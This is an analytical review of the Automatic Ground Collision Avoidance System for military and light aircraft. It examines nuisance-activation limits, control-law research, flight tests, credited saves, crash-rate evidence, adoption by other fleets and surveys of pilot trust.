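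The teams completed 177 test points across the campaign, including high-g manoeuvres and low-angle strafing runs. A test engineer told Briggs that performance met or exceeded the model's predictions, and the Marine officer who headed VX-31's Hornet department said that the system "flew like the simulator". The teams saw only minor anomalies, and none required a design change. That is a good result for a system whose trigger depends on predicting a recovery correctly. But Briggs is a public affairs officer for the Navy programme, and gives neither the number of unwanted activations nor the limit the testers applied, so readers cannot compare the result with the F-16's 1.5 seconds.

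Warning pilots before taking control makes the system easier for them to accept. An attentive pilot can respond and avoid the takeover, and one who has missed every cue has little reason to call the recovery a nuisance. But a useful warning has to leave time to react, so it can come too early for an alert pilot even when the recovery is well timed. In the simplified 45-degree dive, a pilot who needs two seconds to notice an alarm and start pulling has to hear it at about 800 metres, while pilots in the 1997 tests would have been content to wait until 715 metres. The same problem led pilots to ignore earlier alarms. F-16 pilots also get a cue before a fly-up, from the closing chevrons, but the design doesn't rely on them having time to respond.

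### A control law written around the nuisance limit

The 1997 criteria describe what pilots like, and engineers have since tried to express them as mathematical conditions that a controller can satisfy directly. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) use a definition of nuisance-free recovery that requires it to be timely and aggressive. A recovery is timely if the aircraft's smallest clearance over the terrain exactly equals the chosen buffer. It is aggressive if at least one control command stays at its permitted maximum or minimum from the start of the recovery until the aircraft is closest to the ground.

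This definition is stricter than the pilots' standard because it allows only one lowest point, while the pilots accepted a range of starting times up to 1.5 seconds wide. The definition also depends on the size of the buffer. A controller could meet both conditions with a 500-metre buffer, and most fighter pilots would still strongly dislike it.

The F-16's software predicts a whole recovery and compares it with the terrain. Altunkaya and Özkol want to avoid that computing load, so their controller looks only at the aircraft's present state. Let *x* be the height above the terrain plus its buffer. The controller requires that

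*x*″ + *k*₂*x*′ + *k*₁*x* ≥ 0,

where *x*′ is the rate of climb (negative in a dive), *x*″ is the vertical acceleration, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are positive numbers called gains. High above the ground, the last term is large enough to satisfy the condition whatever the pilot does. As the aircraft descends, that term shrinks, until only an upward acceleration can keep the sum from going negative. At each instant the controller chooses the pitch command closest to the pilot's that still satisfies the inequality. A pilot who is already pulling hard enough feels no intervention.

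With badly chosen gains, such a controller starts to pull early and gently, which makes it a nuisance by both criteria. Larger gains make the pull later and sharper. Altunkaya and Özkol set *k*₁ = *k*₂²/4, which gives the quickest approach to the buffer without oscillation. They then used an optimisation program, run in advance, to fit the gains to the aircraft's pitch angle, bank angle and speed. Another layer limits angle of attack and g-load so that the command can't stall or overstress the aircraft.

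In simulation, the design recovered an F-16 from 849 of 850 randomly generated dives, or 99.88 percent, with no reported nuisance activations. Nobody has flown it, and no pilot judged the simulated recoveries, so "no nuisance" here means that they met the mathematical definition. The result is good evidence that a controller can delay its intervention and still recover the aircraft without running a full prediction, provided that the aircraft behaves like the model.

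### Light aircraft in replay and in flight

Light aircraft are a harder test of whether the 1997 criteria apply "the same for all aircraft", because they can't pull 5 g and their pilots spend much of their time close to runways. The FAA-sponsored study *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluated NASA's version for these aircraft without flying the system.

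To measure nuisance activations, the team checked when the software would have intervened on real Cessna 172 flights. Aircraft broadcast their position and velocity about once a second, and the team used recordings of these broadcasts from around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles County. The broadcasts don't include bank angle and other values the software needs, so the team calculated them. It also filled in the gaps between broadcasts, but did not account for wind.

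The recordings from January to April 2021 contained 8,241 usable flight segments and 3,377 hours of flying. The software would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, and 34 percent of the segments had at least one activation. Hook and colleagues call this marginally acceptable, which seems lenient for a system that takes the controls.

Most activations happened near runways, many of them as student pilots practised touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft lands and takes off again without stopping. The software already blocks activations inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the March data, this blocking raised the share of segments with no activation from 40 to 66 percent. But aircraft lining up to land often triggered the system just outside the rectangle. The F-16's system avoids most of these activations by going into standby when the pilot lowers the landing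 gear, but most Cessna 172s have fixed gear, so the software receives no such signal.

The 34 percent figure is somewhat too high as a measure of nuisance activations. Hook and colleagues describe it as the share of flights with unneeded activations, but they judged several activations on one training flight to be justified because the pilot was practising emergency landings away from any runway. Faulty altitude data in the broadcasts caused other activations, though these affected fewer than 1 percent of runs.

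The team tested protection separately, in more than 60,000 simulated flights with randomly chosen starting conditions. The system prevented a collision in 98.45 percent of them. The success rate was highest when the system selected a climbing turn to the right (98.78 percent) and lowest when it selected one to the left (96.61 percent), which is consistent with the team's finding that the software predicted left turns less accurately. Many failures began near stalling speed over very mountainous ground. In most activations, however, the aircraft cleared the terrain by a comfortable distance. Under the F-16's ranking of rules, that is a fault as well as a strength, because some of the protection came from acting earlier than necessary.

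LeClair and colleagues installed a system from the same NASA family in a research aircraft with a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle. They flew 53 sorties totalling 61.3 hours, in cruise, at 500 feet above the ground and around airports. The system avoided the terrain when the crews recreated real accidents. LeClair and colleagues reported low nuisance, but they also found critical deficiencies in the software.

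The results of the test flights and the replay are hard to reconcile. At the Van Nuys rate of two activations an hour, 61.3 hours of flying would have produced about 120 activations, too many for a test crew to describe as low. Different software versions, the reconstructed data and the large amount of landing practice at Van Nuys may each explain part of the difference. A flight test with the Van Nuys mix of student flying would help to explain it.

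The flights also cast doubt on both 1997 criteria as general rules. Certified autopilots usually command less than 2 g, yet LeClair and colleagues found that a gentle recovery could still avoid nuisance activations if the software had several escape paths to choose from. For a civilian pilot who is disoriented and unaware of the danger, they consider an activation acceptable with 4 to 10 seconds to spare. The 1.5-second limit therefore seems specific to fighter pilots.

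### Rare failures, combat and unconscious pilots

Flight tests provide far too few hours to measure the rate of rare failures. If a system runs for *N* hours without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/*N* an hour, with 95 percent confidence, by a standard statistical rule. For 61.3 hours, that upper limit is about one failure every 20 hours. LeClair and colleagues propose a goal of no more than one nuisance activation in 1,000 hours of cruise, and no more than one in 100,000 hours for activations in which a fault puts a safe aircraft at risk of collision. Showing by flight tests alone that a system meets the second goal would take about 300,000 hours without such an activation.

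The F-16 programme's 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure are much stronger evidence, but the same rule only limits the failure rate to about one in 560 fly-ups. That limit also assumes the test points were a random sample of the situations pilots get into, whereas testers choose them deliberately. LeClair and colleagues conclude that designers need very large numbers of randomised simulations as well. Those can cover unusual combinations of speed, attitude and terrain, but they can't expose a fault that the simulation leaves out.

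The 1997 tests also can't establish the limit for combat, because the pilots knew that they were flying at the ground and had little else to attend to. A pilot under fire may want to go lower than he would on a test range, and so accept less than 1.5 seconds. He may also be so absorbed in the fight that he would welcome an earlier recovery. Damage to the aircraft could also make the prediction wrong, because the software assumes a normal pull-up.

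Flight tests also can't fully reproduce the condition of the pilot the system is meant to save. Test crews can't safely black out on purpose near the ground, so a conscious pilot simulates incapacitation by leaving the controls alone. An unconscious pilot might slump against the stick, and a disoriented one might fight a recovery that feels wrong, while a test pilot knows it is right. Altunkaya and Özkol cite research that puts total incapacitation after a G-LOC at 28 seconds. A fly-up can end well before that, in which case the software returns the controls to a pilot who still can't use them and may have to take over again.

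## Credited saves and the limits of counting them

Hundreds of fighters have carried Auto-GCAS since 2014, so their record can provide evidence about the rare failures and real blackouts that flight tests could not cover. The public part of that record is mostly a count of credited saves, events where the responsible organisation judges that the system prevented a crash.

### The count in late 2026

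The latest figure for credited saves is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, from Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch repeated the figure as a minimum on 2 December 2026. Pilots outnumber aircraft by one, presumably because one of the jets was a two-seater.

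The Air Force Research Laboratory figure of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots is probably just older. An earlier article from the laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin also recognised one save of an F-22 in 2022. Adding that jet and its pilot to the earlier count gives 11 and 12, but so would adding one more single-seat F-16.

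The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gave a higher total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The count for all types is therefore between 13 and 15 aircraft, depending on how many of the F-22 events qualify. The table also includes a May 2020 Lockheed Martin message that Defence Blog reproduced.

| Date of count | Source | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
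| August 2016 | Thuloweit | not given | 4 |
| May 2020 | Lockheed Martin, in Defence Blog | 9 F-16s | 10 |
| July 2020 or later | Air Force Research Laboratory | 10 | 11 |
| 2022 | Lockheed Martin, in Popular Science | F-16s not given, 1 F-22 | 11 in F-16s, 1 in an F-22 |
| April 2022 | The Aviationist | 12 F-16s, 3 F-22s | not given |
| December 2026 | Lockheed Martin, in JNS | 12 F-16s | 13 |

The F-16 count has grown very slowly since 2020. Ten saves between September 2014 and July 2020 come to about 1.7 a year. At that rate, the total would have risen by about 11 more by December 2026, but it rose by two. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of a gap that large would be less than one in 500. F-16 pilots may have flown fewer hours or flown more carefully, or the Air Force and Lockheed Martin may have stopped announcing every save. Nobody outside those organisations can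 check which explanation is right.

### Who credits a save, and by what test

Crediting a save requires a judgement about what the pilot would have done in the next few seconds without the software, because nobody can observe what would have happened. For an F-16, Lockheed Martin normally analyses data from the activation. The Air Force Safety Center makes its own judgement, and a safety office in the Defense Department can make another.

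Popular Science found that these bodies disagreed about how many of three F-22 events were saves. The Safety Center and the F-22 programme office counted all three. The Defense Department office accepted only one after reviewing mishap reports and pilot interviews. Lockheed Martin lacked the onboard data for its usual analysis, so it followed the department's count.

The event that everyone accepts took place in Alaska in June 2020. The pilot was flying on instruments in poor visibility and concentrating on a cockpit display when the jet rolled to 135 degrees, partly upside down, and began to dive and accelerate. The software took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 miles per hour. By the end of the recovery, the jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground.

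In March 2021 another F-22 pilot lost sight of his opponent during a practice dogfight over the Pacific. While looking for the other aircraft, he flew into a 42-degree dive at about 800 miles per hour. The software took control at 4,520 feet, and the jet came within 1,730 feet of the water. The simple formula for height lost in a 5 g pull gives about 2,660 feet for that dive, close to the 2,790 feet the jet lost.

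The jet was descending at about 785 feet a second, so a 5 g recovery could have started roughly two seconds later and still cleared the water. A reviewer who calls the event a save has to believe that the pilot would not have looked up in those two seconds. That is plausible for a man absorbed in a search but not certain, which is one reason people could disagree about this event.

The weakest credited save is from December 2016, over the Gulf of Mexico. A disoriented pilot descended through 2,000 feet without noticing that the nose was low. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and he recovered at 1,430 feet without the system taking control. The Safety Center credited the system because he would probably have "flown below the 1,000 feet floor or impacted the water" without it. Only the second outcome is a crash, and at the reported rate of descent he was still almost ten seconds from the water.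 The event may show the value of a good warning, but it is not evidence for automatic takeover.

The F-22's fixed altitude floor, which the pilot sets, makes these judgements harder. The F-16's system triggers a fly-up when it predicts that a crash is very close. An F-22 can cross its floor with time left to avoid a crash, and the Safety Center acknowledged that this leaves more room for interpretation.

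### The Arizona save, by altitude

The rescue of the trainee Ocho in May 2016 is a much stronger case, and the public record of it is unusually detailed. Hobbs and colleagues reconstruct the dive. He was turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots when he passed out, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds:

- At 12,500 feet, his instructor called "two recover" over the radio ("two" being the student's aircraft).
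- Just above 11,000 feet, a cockpit voice warned "altitude, altitude", and the instructor repeated his call.
- At about 9,000 feet, the instructor shouted the call a third time, and Auto-GCAS began the recovery at about the same moment.
- At around 8,000 feet, the cockpit warning changed to "pull up".
- The jet levelled off less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Shapiro's figure of under 4,400 feet fits this account if he measured from sea level and the desert there is about 1,500 feet above it. The aircraft descended at an average of more than 900 feet a second, so all three radio calls came within about four seconds. A conscious pilot might have responded to the first call.

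Ocho pulled back on the stick when he woke, but he probably could not have saved himself without the system. He had less than 3,000 feet to spare and would have lost at least 900 with every second of delay. That left about three seconds to come round, understand the dive, roll upright and pull, and by his own account he was confused for one of them. He also seems to have woken unusually fast. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average G-LOC at 12 seconds of incapacitation and another 15 of recovery, so a typical pilot would have hit the ground before he could fly again. Crediting the system with this save is therefore about as secure as a judgement of this kind can be.

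### Forecasts and the business case

Before the software entered service, the Air Force forecast that it would save 14 aircraft, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the F-16. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) reports these figures and a plan to equip about 640 jets. The system has been credited with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, so it appears to be close to the forecast for aircraft and above it for people, with years of flying left.

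However, the two figures for people measure different things. The 34 F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004 killed 24 people, or about 0.7 per aircraft, because some pilots ejected or otherwise survived. Multiplying 14 aircraft by that ratio gives almost exactly 10, so the forecasters probably counted only the people who would have died. The count of saves includes everyone on board. At the old ratio, 12 saved aircraft correspond to eight or nine prevented deaths, which is a good result against the forecast but does not yet exceed it.

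The financial return is harder to assess. At the forecast's value of about 38 million dollars per F-16, the 12 saved jets would be worth about 450 million. Colonel Mapes claimed a return of 65 dollars for every dollar spent. If he based that on the same 530 million, the implied cost is only about 8 million dollars, or 13,000 dollars a jet. That might cover a software update for jets whose computers could already run it, but not three decades of research and testing, so his ratio reflects at most the cost of the programme's last step.

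Shapiro adds that savings could exceed 18 billion dollars once the F-22 and F-35 have the software. That total looks far too high. According to Lockheed Martin, the F-35 programme office estimates that the software will prevent a little over 26 collisions, so even with some F-22s included, each saved aircraft would have to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Air Force Research Laboratory also claims that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. The service record can't confirm a figure that precise. If the system had faced 12 otherwise certain crashes and prevented all of them, its true success rate could still be as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting 98 percent at the same confidence would take about 150 saves without a failure. The claim may be right, but it has to rest on analysis of old accidents and simulated recoveries, because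 the saves provide little evidence for it.

### Crashes since 2014

A count of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The FAA VAIL Project claims that no F-16 had a CFIT accident in more than eight years after the Air Force installed the software, and that the fatality rate fell to zero. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, claimed more narrowly that the software had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s, the newer models that received it first.

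The claim of zero is false for Air Force F-16s as a whole. On 4 April 2018 Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds, the service's display team, died in Nevada while practising the "High Show" version of the team's display, according to Air Combat Command's *F-16CM Thunderbird Accident Investigation Released*. Air Force Times' *thunderbirds pilot killed in crash lost consciousness in high g maneuver* (2018) reports that he flew upside down for about 22 seconds, about 5,500 feet above the ground, at up to minus 2 g. He then pulled down into a half loop and reached 8.56 g after five seconds. Negative g lowers a pilot's tolerance of the positive g that follows, and he blacked out. The Associated Press' *Air Force*, a news report on the investigation, gives a blackout of about five seconds and an impact speed of about 450 miles per hour.

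The pilot blacked out in a working aircraft, the same kind of emergency that Ocho survived. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* identifies the jet as an F-16CM, one of the modernised models due to receive Auto-GCAS by 2014. The jet could therefore probably run the software, but it is unclear whether the software was installed and active that day. A display pilot has a reason to switch it off, because it might interrupt a planned dive toward the ground.

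If Auto-GCAS was active, it might have had room to recover the jet. At 450 miles per hour, a 5 g pull-up loses about 950 feet of altitude from a 45-degree dive and about 3,000 feet from a vertical one. Del Bagno's jet covered about 3,300 feet in its last five seconds, so a recovery was feasible from a moderate dive and barely possible from a vertical one. The crash refutes even the narrower claim if the system was on and had good data. If it was off, the crash shows that the system can't help pilots who fly without it.

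The crash in Michigan on 8 December 2020 raises the question of data. Captain Durwood Jones of the Wisconsin Air National Guard died on a night flight in his F-16, and Air Force investigators attributed the accident to spatial disorientation while he was dealing with a navigation problem. It is unclear whether that problem made the integrity monitors block a fly-up. If it did, the software followed its design rules but gave no protection.

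That possibility weakens the argument that an inactive system leaves the pilot no worse off than before. A navigation fault also distracts the pilot and may remove information he needs to stay oriented, so the software is most likely to be unavailable when the risk of disorientation has risen.

A third death is easier to explain, because the jet may well have lacked the collision avoidance software. Matthew LaCourse, a civilian pilot with a target squadron at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, crashed in November 2014, within weeks of the software entering service, and a target squadron was unlikely to receive it early. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spatial Disorientation Led to Fatal F-16 Crash* reports that hard manoeuvring disturbed the fluid in his inner ears, so he misjudged his bank, pitch and position. Losing sight of his flight lead contributed, much as losing sight of an opponent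 did in the F-22 event over the Pacific.

The claim of zero crashes can hold if it covers only F-16s that had the software installed and switched on, were supplying it with good data, and had their landing gear up. Each condition makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to a pilot, who wants to know the chance of hitting the ground on an ordinary flight, including the risk from faults.

### What crash rates could establish

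Comparing crash rates before and after 2014 avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to judge what would have happened in each event. If Auto-GCAS works, the drop in crashes below the number expected at the pre-2014 rate should roughly match the number of credited saves.

A rough version of that check is encouraging. If 600 equipped F-16s each flew 300 hours a year, the figure Griffin and colleagues assume, they flew about a million hours between September 2014 and July 2020. Ten saves in that time is about one every 100,000 hours. The 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004 averaged about 2.6 a year, which is also one every 100,000 hours if the whole fleet then flew about 270,000 hours a year. Using the actual flight hours would change the result, but the number of saves is at least of the right order of magnitude to account for the crashes that did not happen.

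Luck is also unlikely to explain the absence of crashes. If the equipped jets would have averaged only one ground collision a year without the software, the chance of none in eight years would be about one in 3,000. Even if Del Bagno's and Jones's crashes both count as failures, the chance of two or fewer in that time would be only about one in 70. The evidence for a large reduction therefore doesn't depend on crashes having fallen to zero.

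Such a comparison cannot show that the software caused the whole drop. Training, cockpit displays and missions also changed between the 1990s and the late 2010s, and a fleet that spends less time at low altitude will hit the ground less often with or without Auto-GCAS. Sources also disagree about the share of losses that ground collisions caused in the earlier period. Lockheed Martin puts it at 26 percent, while the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to them.

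It would be better to compare newer and older F-16s over the same years. The newer jets had the software from 2014, while the older ones went without it for several more years. If ground collisions per flying hour fell in the newer jets and stayed level in the older ones, changes in Air Force training or policy could not easily explain the difference. The two groups would need to fly similar missions, and with so few crashes the result would still have a wide margin of error.

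Pilots who trust the system might also fly slightly closer to the limit, so some saves would come from situations they would otherwise have avoided. The number of saves would then exceed the number of crashes prevented. A crash rate already includes that effect, which is another reason to prefer it to a count of saves.

### Unwanted fly-ups in service

An assessment of the system would have to weigh saves against nuisance activations, but the published counts cover only saves. Saves are also more likely to attract attention, because a save leads to a review and often a news story, while a pilot may treat an unneeded pull-up as an irritation and carry on.

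The system appears to have needed correction. DefenceTalk reports that, after the 2010 flight tests, engineers adjusted its predictions, recoveries, altitude buffers and cockpit controls to extend protection and reduce nuisance. In August 2016, almost two years after the software entered service, the test squadron at Edwards was still testing fixes for problems "found in the field", according to Thuloweit. Some may have been nuisance activations, though he does not describe them.

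As far as is publicly known, nobody has attributed a crash to a fly-up. That is reassuring about the first design rule, since such a crash would have led to a full investigation. Lesser harm, such as a strained neck or a spoiled attack, would be much easier to miss.

### The spread to other fleets

By 2022 the software was on every active F-22, nearly every Air Force F-35A and about two thirds of the service's F-16s, according to figures the Safety Center gave Popular Science. For the older F-16s, engineers at Edwards tested digital cards that fit into the analogue flight computer and let it run programs such as Auto-GCAS. Lockheed Martin expected the Air National Guard's Block 30 jets to start receiving the system in 2020.

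The F-35 followed in 2019, after flight tests ended in 2018. Lockheed Martin plans for the system to protect more than 3,200 F-35s worldwide. Neither the company's count of saves nor the Air Force's 2022 count includes an F-35. This is weak evidence of a problem, because the programme office expected few saves. Its forecast comes to about one prevented collision for every 120 F-35s over the life of the fleet, compared with one for every 46 jets in the 2012 forecast for the F-16.

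The US Navy was much slower to adopt automatic recovery. It has tested ATAWS, its warning-first system, on older Hornets. But the Super Hornet and its electronic-warfare version, the EA-18G Growler, had only warnings. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Navy acknowledged that Auto-GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over the previous two decades. The Aviationist reports that the Navy asked industry for the necessary software in November 2025, and the House version of the annual defence bill would have required a purchasing plan by March 2026. The Navy was ready to begin installing the system by September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

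Israel is adding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to its F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, which Lockheed Martin announced on 2 December 2026. Tal Galor, who heads the company's Israeli branch, said installation was about to begin. The system has a long record in American service, but Israel's pilots, terrain and missions may produce a different balance of rescues and nuisance activations.

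The Navy's programme may produce the better evidence. The Navy can't equip every Super Hornet at once, so some will fly with the system and others without it during the same years. If the Navy publishes ground collisions and unwanted activations per flying hour for both groups, analysts can estimate the takeover's benefits and drawbacks without deciding what each rescued pilot would have done.

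## What surveys and interviews with pilots found

Auto-GCAS protects only pilots who leave it on, so its value depends partly on what they think of it. The Air Force began funding research into this before the system entered service. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a study of the system's developers and testers that Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led from 2012 to 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory then planned a four-year field study of pilots who flew with the system in ordinary service, starting with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea.

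In this research, trusting a machine means being willing to be vulnerable to what it does. Pilots who trust a system too little may switch it off even though it would help them (disuse), while those who trust it too much may rely on it for something it was not built to do (misuse).

### Test pilots and engineers

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had all flown with Auto-GCAS. Half of them had worked with it for at least two and a half years. The pilots filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews. The researchers also watched test missions, went to test pilots' conferences and joined the pilots for meals. In the parallel study, Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers from the programme and interviewed 12 of them.

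Both groups named the highest level on a ten-level automation scale that they would be comfortable with for Auto-GCAS. Niedober and colleagues report that 80 percent of the engineers (12 of 15) and 65 percent of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the human. The pilot figure can't be exact for a group of 15, since nine pilots would be 60 percent and ten would be 67 percent. Koltai and colleagues say only that a majority chose level 7, which is probably the safest description.

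That majority is still interesting, because test pilots train to be self-reliant and might have been expected to resent a machine that takes the controls. But the question was about a system that already worked at roughly level 7, and these pilots had spent years testing it. Most of them accepted the system they had helped to develop, but their answers don't show how much authority they would give another machine. Most also stopped short of level 10, where the computer decides whether the human finds out what it did.

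The engineers also guessed how the pilots would answer, and the most common guess was level 7, at 46 percent. Niedober and colleagues take this as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots, which seems generous. Fewer than half guessed correctly, and an engineer who assumed that pilots shared his own view would usually have guessed level 7 too.

The researchers asked participants to show how their trust had changed on a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marked trust that exactly matched capability. Eleven pilots marked where they had started and ended up. They tended to start well below the line and finish slightly below it. The engineers' marks followed the same pattern. Both groups described the remaining gap as healthy scepticism, which they considered part of their job.

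This result is weaker than it looks because the pilots estimated the system's capability as well as their own trust. A mark near the line shows only that a pilot's trust matched that pilot's opinion of the system. A pilot who greatly overrated the system, and trusted it accordingly, would also have made a mark on the line.

Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who had developed and tested the system may have been biased in its favour. The researchers were not fully independent either. Mark Skoog, the NASA project leader, co-authored both studies, and the Air Force paid for them. Lyons and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, also interviewed 15 test pilots as part of this project. These are almost certainly the same 15 pilots as in the study by Koltai and colleagues, so their answers should be counted only once.

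### One survey of operational pilots, analysed twice

In *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016), Lyons, Ho and colleagues report an online survey of 142 ordinary F-16 pilots, who had no stake in the system's development. They asked the pilots about their attitudes to the system and measured several psychological factors. They found that trust was related to three kinds of factors, which they call human, learned and situational. This fits earlier laboratory research, most of which studied people whose lives did not depend on the machine.

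*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, 2017), a doctoral dissertation, analysed answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Richardson, Truong and Choi later published the analysis as an article, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019). These are almost certainly the same 142 pilots as in the 2016 paper. Richardson co-wrote that paper, Ho sat on his dissertation committee, and both groups answered soon after the system entered service. The dissertation and the 2016 paper therefore can't confirm each other, because an unusual group of respondents would distort both in the same way.

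According to the technology acceptance model, a standard account of why people take up new tools, people use a tool if they find it useful, and they are more likely to find it useful if it is easy to use. Richardson tested this with structural equation modelling. The method treats an attitude, such as a belief that the system is useful, as a hidden quantity that influences a person's answers to several questions. It then estimates how strongly these hidden quantities are related.

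Richardson and colleagues found a strong relationship between usefulness and use, and a medium-sized one between ease of use and usefulness. The software runs in the background and gives pilots little to operate, so it makes sense that ease of use would matter less than usefulness.

Pilots answered the survey only once, so the model can't show that finding the system useful made them use it. Some may instead have come to value a system because their jets already had it. The study also measured use from the pilots' own answers, not from recordings of the cockpit switches.

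At the time of the 2016 study, about 12 percent of the 142 pilots (roughly 17) had experienced an activation. The others had to judge Auto-GCAS from training, from what colleagues told them and from flying with it without it activating. Test pilots had seen the fly-up work repeatedly, so the two groups based their trust on very different experience, even where their opinions matched.

The 12 percent figure is also indirect evidence about unwanted fly-ups, for which the record is missing. By August 2016 the Air Force credited the system with saving four pilots. Even if all four had answered the survey, about 13 of the 17 pilots had experienced an activation that nobody credited as a save. Some of those activations may have been training demonstrations or timely recoveries that the pilot never reported, but some were probably nuisance activations. A count of saves therefore leaves out most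 of the activations that pilots experienced.

### What made pilots trust it

One engineer in the study by Niedober and colleagues gave two separate ratings of pilots' trust, one for their trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for their trust that it would stay out of the way. The distinction is useful because a pilot could firmly believe that the system would save the aircraft and still object to its interruptions.

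Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, and that they became much more accepting once they stopped worrying that it would interfere. Several pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system did not act before they would have. The engineers had hoped for this when they based the nuisance budget on pilots' own recoveries.

The pilots' experience of the system working came next. They had flown at the ground many times and watched the system recover the aircraft. They also liked the manoeuvre because they train to recover the same way, by rolling to wings level and pulling hard. The chevrons on the head-up display helped too, because they kept the 5 g pull from surprising the pilots.

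Some of the pilots' trust in the system came from their trust in people. Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the programme's engineers and managers, and some said that this had raised their trust in the system before they flew it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it. Most operational pilots had never met the engineers and had to rely on what they heard.

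*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of the Air Force's field study, in which researchers interviewed operational F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had formed and changed. Pilots generally received the system well. It had already saved lives by the time of the interviews, and this was among the things that strengthened their trust.

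Ho and colleagues conclude that pilots trusted the system appropriately. This is a stronger claim than that pilots liked it, because it requires knowing how much trust the system deserves. When the article appeared, Auto-GCAS had been in service for less than three years and had only a handful of credited saves, so nobody could have checked pilots' opinions against a well-measured failure rate. The conclusion is reasonable if it means only that pilots had sensible grounds for their opinions.

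### Faults, rumours and reputation

Unwanted fly-ups lower trust because they take control from a pilot who is flying the aircraft properly. But Ho and colleagues found that pilots tended to attribute faults to hardware problems, and that this helped sustain their trust in Auto-GCAS.

Excusing the software is somewhat reasonable, because a failed sensor is weak evidence about the software's quality. But the pilot loses the protection whichever part fails, so pilots who excuse the software may trust the whole installation slightly too much.

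False rumours hurt the system's reputation. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it. They also met pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS but had flown with something else. Similar acronyms, three decades of prototypes and possibly some deliberate rumour-spreading by opponents added to the confusion. If pilots can't tell which system they flew, a survey of their opinions of Auto-GCAS will partly reflect their experience of other systems.

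A fly-up could also embarrass a pilot, because it suggests that he was about to crash. Ho and colleagues were surprised to hear that activations did not damage reputation, probably meaning pilots' standing with their colleagues. If that holds generally, pilots have less reason to hide activations or to switch the system off to avoid them. But interviews may not be the best way to find out, since a pilot worried about his reputation has a reason not to say so.

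Test pilots also expected age to matter. Many contrasted an older "fly-by-the-seat-of-your-pants" generation with a younger "Nintendo" one that had grown up with automation. At test pilots' conferences, Koltai and colleagues heard older pilots insist that automation could not replace them. A few participants with experience abroad thought pilots from more hierarchical air forces would comply more readily with the system. Nobody tested this idea, which is closer to a stereotype than a finding, and every pilot in the study was born in the United States. The countries now buying the system would do better to survey their own pilots.

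### Switching the system off

It remains unclear how often pilots switch Auto-GCAS off. Richardson and colleagues' model relates pilots' attitudes to their self-reported use of the system, but does not measure how often they switch it off. Flight recordings could answer this if they store the switch's position, and they would also show whether pilots switch the system off for particular missions or out of general dislike.

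In interviews, a number of test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto-GCAS would be good for their fellow pilots but that they would not need it themselves. Fighter pilots need a lot of confidence to do their job, and this attitude follows naturally from it. But the attitude is dangerous if pilots' use of the system depends on how useful they think it is, because a pilot who thinks the system is for other people has little reason to put up with even one unwanted fly-up.

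The same belief that good pilots do not crash slowed the programme down, because some of the people who controlled funding still held it. Koltai and colleagues came across the saying that controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) "weeds out the weak". But Griffin and colleagues found from accident records that flying experience had no influence on CFIT rates.

### Whether pilots fly lower

The opposite worry is that pilots will take more risks because they expect the system to save them. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said that he had flown "lower more comfortably" with it.

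Much of the argument was about the chevrons. Some test pilots wanted them off by default because a pilot could use them to judge how much lower he could go, while others thought the warning was worth that risk. Pilots who tested the system during development generally preferred them off, and those who tested it for operational use generally preferred them on. The field interviews gave the critics some support. Ho and colleagues report that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations, which they had not anticipated.

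There is evidence that some pilots might fly differently and that at least one test pilot did, but none of it measures how low pilots fly. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment in which some pilots would fly with the chevrons and others without, and researchers would compare their altitudes with an earlier baseline. Recordings from real flights would be even better. Analysts could use them to compare the lowest heights the same pilots reached on the same training routes before and after their jets received the system.

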